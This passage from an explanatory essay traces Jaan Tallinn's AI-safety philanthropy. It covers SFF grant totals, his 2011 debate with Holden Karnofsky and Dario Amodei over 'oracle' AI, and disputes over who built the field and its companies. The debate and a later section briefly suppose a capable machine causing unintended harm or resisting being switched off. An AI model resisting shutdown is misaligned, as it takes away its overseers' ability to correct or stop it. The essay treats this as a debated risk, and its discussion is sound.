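Yudkowsky's old institute, MIRI, was awarded $1.61 million in this round, more than in the first nine years of Tallinn's support. But $1.39 million of that was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 to make groups less dependent on a single funder, and gave applicants who accepted one a boost in their evaluation. Lightcone, also on the list, revived LessWrong and runs Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where Hsu interviewed Tallinn.

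The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its recommenders as a regularly changing group of independent assessors. None of the three Main Track recommenders named in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) appears among the four named a year later. But the recommenders still come from a small circle. The 2025 panel included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of CSER, and Nathan Labenz, who has interviewed Tallinn at least twice. MIRI's money came almost entirely from a different panel. Even so, Tallinn has delegated his decisions mostly to people who already share his concerns, which is probably what he wants.

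### The yearly totals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals for each round through 2024. With the 2025 round included, they come to about $146 million.

| Year | SFF total | Rounds included |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | Last quarter only |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two, including $9.6 million organized by Lightspeed Grants |
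| 2024 | $24.0 million | A general round and one for hardware safeguards |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One |

Some of this money came from other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) called Tallinn its largest funder in late 2023, and in 2025 he was the only one. These sums also leave out some of his own giving. His own total for 2024 is more than twice SFF's, so at least half of his grants that year seem to have gone through other channels. One of them may be SFF's Initiative Committee, which started making grants without applications in 2024.

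Most of the spending goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 recipients based on their websites, and puts 86% of the money in AI and 7% in biological risks. The split is rough, since many groups work on more than one cause, but it matches Tallinn's priorities in 2018, when he told a dinner companion in Cambridge that he was not interested in near-term risks.

He is less confident about what the grants achieve. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he told Hsu, meaning that it is easier to be sure of having an effect than to be sure the effect is good. Much of the safety community's technical research has also helped companies build more capable AI. In 2025, a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his fortune before AI arrives. He said he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious to him what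 to spend it on.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds, with announcements throughout the autumn. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigns $10–20 million of that to the Main Track, again with six recommenders. Every round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of its forecast range. In 2025, when Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million, the recommendations came to more than three times that amount.

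## What is the story used to prove, and does it prove it?

Within two years of Tallinn's first cheque, the Singularity Institute was citing him as evidence for its argument. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told Jasen Murray and others at the institute that many impressive people spoke at their conferences but few explicitly endorsed their mission. They named Thiel and Tallinn, and said Tallinn had searched the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their argument, hadn't found one, and was now a donor. Karnofsky had not heard of him, and said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

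Karnofsky already agreed that a badly designed superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, but he doubted the institute's team and methods. He also thought rebuttals might be missing because the people best placed to write them were ignoring the institute. Tallinn's search couldn't rule this out. If no expert has worked through an argument, someone who asks around for a few days will find no rebuttal, whether the argument is good or bad.

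### The call and the emails

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who would co-found Anthropic ten years later. Karnofsky first asked which of the institute's papers or tools would help to make AI safe. Tallinn said that he had limited knowledge of its research, and that its most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem. He had talked to the staff and could vouch for their intelligence, but he was endorsing their concern about AI much more than their work on addressing it.

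Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if it may be too early to find one. Karnofsky thought building safety tools so far ahead was like designing Facebook before the internet existed, but Tallinn preferred to compare it to defusing a bomb.

Amodei doubted that there was a bomb of the kind Tallinn had in mind. He thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He also thought the bomb might look quite different from what people expected, and the steps they thought would defuse it might set it off. Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given what humans had done to the planet in 100,000 years, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who thought the institute's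 work couldn't be useful. His reply gives a fair reason to expect much smarter machines to change the world, but no reason to think the institute's tools would help, which was what Amodei had questioned.

The emails that followed ran until late June. Most concern Karnofsky's "oracle", an AI that would report predictions without acting on them. Tallinn first answered that such a machine would be either weak or unsafe. This didn't satisfy Karnofsky, so he sketched the oracle in code. The program works out what the user wants and goes through a fixed list of possible actions. It predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes, and prints the best action. Nothing in it buys more computers or rewrites the program. Karnofsky asked which step was supposed to be dangerous.

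Tallinn chose the prediction step. He argued that anything that predicted the whole world better than people could would already have to be a general intelligence, so Karnofsky had hidden all the difficulties in that one line of code. He asked what the oracle would do with a really hard question, and what would stop it from causing damage while it worked out the answer. Karnofsky replied that computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world. Neither man changes the other's mind on this point in Karnofsky and Tallinn.

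They also disagreed about whether such a program could improve itself. Karnofsky thought it would probably predict things using a copy of the human method, which evolution had tuned over millions of years of trial and error in the real world. A machine couldn't repeat that process, so it might be far smarter than people and still unable to find a better method. Tallinn thought evolution had left plenty of room for improvement, because human reasoning is recent, built from unsuitable materials, and selected for the survival of genes rather than for accuracy.

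Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance that someone would create human-level AI within two decades. Karnofsky didn't find this unreasonable, so the timing of AI was not the problem.

On 24 June, Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position as a single claim. The claim was that, barring other disasters, there was at least a 99% chance that the first general AI would be an oracle AND that it would have no harmful side effects AND that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of this claim being true below 10% based on the number of "ANDs" alone, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence. The arithmetic supports his doubt, because for three conditions to hold together with 99% probability, each needs a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before it.

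Karnofsky answered that this wasn't quite his view. He thought it most likely that specialised AI tools would make the institute's work obsolete before any general AI existed, and he saw a strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. He also said that any prediction can be rewritten as a long string of conditions, and he thought the case for the institute depended on such a string. A general AI would have to arrive suddenly, act on its own and rewrite itself. It would have to arrive before better tools for studying the problem, and its builders would have to use the institute's results. If each of these five conditions has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is about 8%. Someone who shared Tallinn's sense of the stakes might still fund the work at those odds, so part of the disagreement was about how to act on small probabilities.

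*GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a LessWrong post from the same year, quotes Karnofsky as saying that he appreciated Tallinn's thoughtfulness but still disagreed with the institute. He thought their differences had more to do with philosophy and guesses about how people would use AI than with computer science or programming.

If Karnofsky was right about this, the story of the engineer who found no flaw is much weaker evidence, because Tallinn's authority came from software and the disputed questions were mostly not about software. Tallinn disagreed with the diagnosis. He thought that he and Karnofsky had found one concrete disagreement, about the probability of the oracle scenario, and that it explained the rest. But that probability depends heavily on what developers would choose to do with an oracle, and a good programmer is only somewhat better placed than other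 people to predict that.

Tallinn did have some advantage. He told Karnofsky that software teams are always short of talent, so they would be tempted to use an early AI as another programmer. Fifteen years later, he pointed out to Hsu that AI coding agents were helping to build the next generation of AI. But this is also closer to what Karnofsky had expected, which was people and machines developing better tools together, than to a program that rewrites itself overnight.

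### Why there was no rebuttal

By early 2015, Karnofsky had changed his mind and saw AI with the wrong goals as a real risk and an outstanding cause for philanthropy. Amodei later built large language models at OpenAI, then left to start Anthropic. By Tallinn's account, he called for some kind of slowdown in January 2026.

Tallinn's arguments were not among Karnofsky's main reasons for changing his mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explains that he used to take the lack of expert support for the institute as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. He also expected AI researchers to ignore or pan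 Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it got a great deal of positive attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read made the argument Karnofsky himself had made about tools that don't act.

He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. This is probably also why Tallinn found no rebuttal in 2009, when hardly anyone had tried to write one. His search was decent evidence that the argument deserved more work, but weak evidence that it was correct.

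Tallinn seems to have been right to doubt that oracles would come first, though neither man gave much weight to the reason in 2011. Karnofsky found it hard to imagine general intelligence emerging from trial and error, because he thought the program would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He later decided that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful behaviour, might make it easier to build a system that acts than one that only advises.

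### Did the essays build the movement?

Tallinn is a convenient example for anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's writing created the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the general claim that modern AI alignment "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky". During Tallinn's 2026 conversation with Hsu, another interviewer called Yudkowsky "the gateway drug for existential risk", and Tallinn agreed. But they were talking at Lighthaven, where one mostly meets people whom Yudkowsky did lead to existential risk.

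Karnofsky is a useful comparison because he met the same ideas at about the same time, in 2007, through members of Yudkowsky's circle, including Michael Vassar. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias, liked its style of reasoning, and thought the subject deserved more attention. He still spent years as one of the institute's most careful critics. According to Open Philanthropy, he credits the largest changes in his view to Bostrom's book and the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. When he skimmed the book before publication, he thought its message was very similar to the one the institute had been arguing without much success, but clearer and more careful. So the blog could interest a sympathetic reader without persuading him, and much the same argument was more persuasive in a book by an Oxford philosopher.

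Tallinn's institute organised the Puerto Rico conference, so he probably did more to change Karnofsky's mind by helping to bring AI researchers together than through six weeks of email.

The worry is also much older than the blog. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that more capable machines brought the "dominance of the machine" nearer. But neither Wiener's warning nor Good's 1965 paper produced a movement in the following decades. Since the idea already existed, Yudkowsky's contribution was more likely his long elaboration of it, along with an organisation and a readership.

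Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe what grew up around that readership in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, merged into one that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. For this student, online writing is one step among several. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of a later talk by Ahmed (2025) describes this "field-building" as deliberate. Her work better explains how the field keeps going than who started it, so Yudkowsky could still have played a large early role.

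The field now has research programmes that Yudkowsky did little to shape. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another LessWrong post, maps about 115 organisations and 17 directions of work. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed minds, came fairly directly from his institute. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, came more from machine learning.

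### The other funders

The Singularity Institute also had funding before Tallinn. In the year before Karnofsky's February 2011 interview, it raised $500,000–700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half.

Soon after he became involved, Tallinn went to see Thiel with a list of things he could do with his time and his name. Recruiting other wealthy people was near the top, but Thiel told him not to bother with that. In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, an episode recorded early in the Covid pandemic, Tallinn admits that Thiel was right. He had talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so", with very little result. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, did take up the cause, but Tallinn says they did so "completely independently of me".

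The thousand can't be an exact count. There were only about two thousand billionaires in the world in 2020, and Tallinn would have had to meet nearly two a week for eleven years. But even if he meant a few hundred rich people, he had little success persuading them. His own conversion is a bad guide to how rich people usually respond to the argument, even when they hear it from another rich person.

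The other funders' histories are stronger evidence against Tallinn's importance than against Yudkowsky's, because Musk and Moskovitz came to AI risk without Tallinn but perhaps not without Yudkowsky. According to Fortune (2020), Bostrom's views influenced Musk. Bostrom's book covered much of the same ground as Yudkowsky's essays, but Bostrom also influenced Yudkowsky's circle, which was recommending his papers in 2007. Moskovitz became the main funder of Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, and Karnofsky had first heard about AI risk from Yudkowsky's circle. Martin Rees is the clearest case of a separate route, because he came to existential risk through biotechnology and other dangers.

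### A few rich men and one writer

Critics tell much the same story to discredit the field. They argue that if one blogger supplied the ideas and a handful of technology millionaires paid for them, the public should be suspicious when governments adopt those ideas as neutral expertise. In a special issue of the journal First Monday, Ahmed and colleagues point to the "large infusions of capital" behind AI safety, particularly from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who suspect that "a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

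In the same issue, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. They trace the pursuit of human-level AI, by both enthusiasts and worriers, to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and that family to eugenics. On their account, Tallinn and the people building AI belong to the same movement, which diverts attention from the harm AI already does.

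None of this settles whether a capable machine would resist being switched off, because that doesn't depend on who funded the argument or who failed to refute it. The criticism works better against the field's priorities. Donors decide which questions get researchers, and people who learned about AI from the same forums may share the same blind spots. Tallinn partly agrees. On Hsu's podcast, he told another interviewer that people who select themselves into AI safety tend not to be "median people", and that a broader coalition would be valuable. He thinks campaigners should admit that AI's other problems are real, but he won't campaign on those problems as an indirect way to reduce the risk of extinction.

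The amounts spent also complicate the claim that money has made the AI safety field powerful. Tallinn estimates that the world spends roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, energy and training, and less than $1 billion on AI safety. These are rough figures from an interested party, and he concedes that it's hard to say what counts as safety. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, anyone worried about wealth shaping AI has more reason to worry about the money spent building it. The field didn't depend on its most extravagant donor either, since Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" after FTX had gone bankrupt.

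### Did the warnings help start the companies?

People who take the danger seriously make the most uncomfortable use of the story. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took its goal seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise describes Altman as inspired by the "doomer" canon to found the company.

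The claim about DeepMind has support beyond Altman, who may have enjoyed giving a fierce critic credit for OpenAI. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, and that Thiel's firm invested that autumn. Tallinn didn't meet Demis Hassabis until the following year. Yudkowsky's warnings probably did help DeepMind get started, but Tallinn's conversion wasn't necessary for that.

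After that, each new company gave worried people a reason to start another. Fortune says OpenAI began as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and lists Tallinn among its early backers. Amodei then pushed OpenAI to move faster. According to henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Amodei wanted to train a language model on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. He later left to found Anthropic, and Tallinn led the first investment in it.

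Tallinn has several replies. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He also said that "Plan A failed", because people who were worried in private avoided acting on it in public. In online discussions, he has argued that Anthropic would have existed without him, since prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He adds that his investments pay for his donations, which the world needs most if AI advances quickly. He has still called the criticism fair. Before backing Anthropic, he worried about seeming to approve of it and discussed the decision with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He also admits that his plan works badly if AI arrives very soon, since he can't easily sell shares in start-ups.

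The argument that someone else would have paid is fairly convincing for Anthropic, whose founders were already well known in 2021. It is weaker for DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 wanted to pay for an attempt at general-purpose AI. The early believers may have made a real difference to the timing there, but nobody can say how much, since Google or another large company might have made the same progress a few years later with less interest in safety. Amodei had suggested to Tallinn in 2011 that a correct warning can still make things worse, saying that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off.
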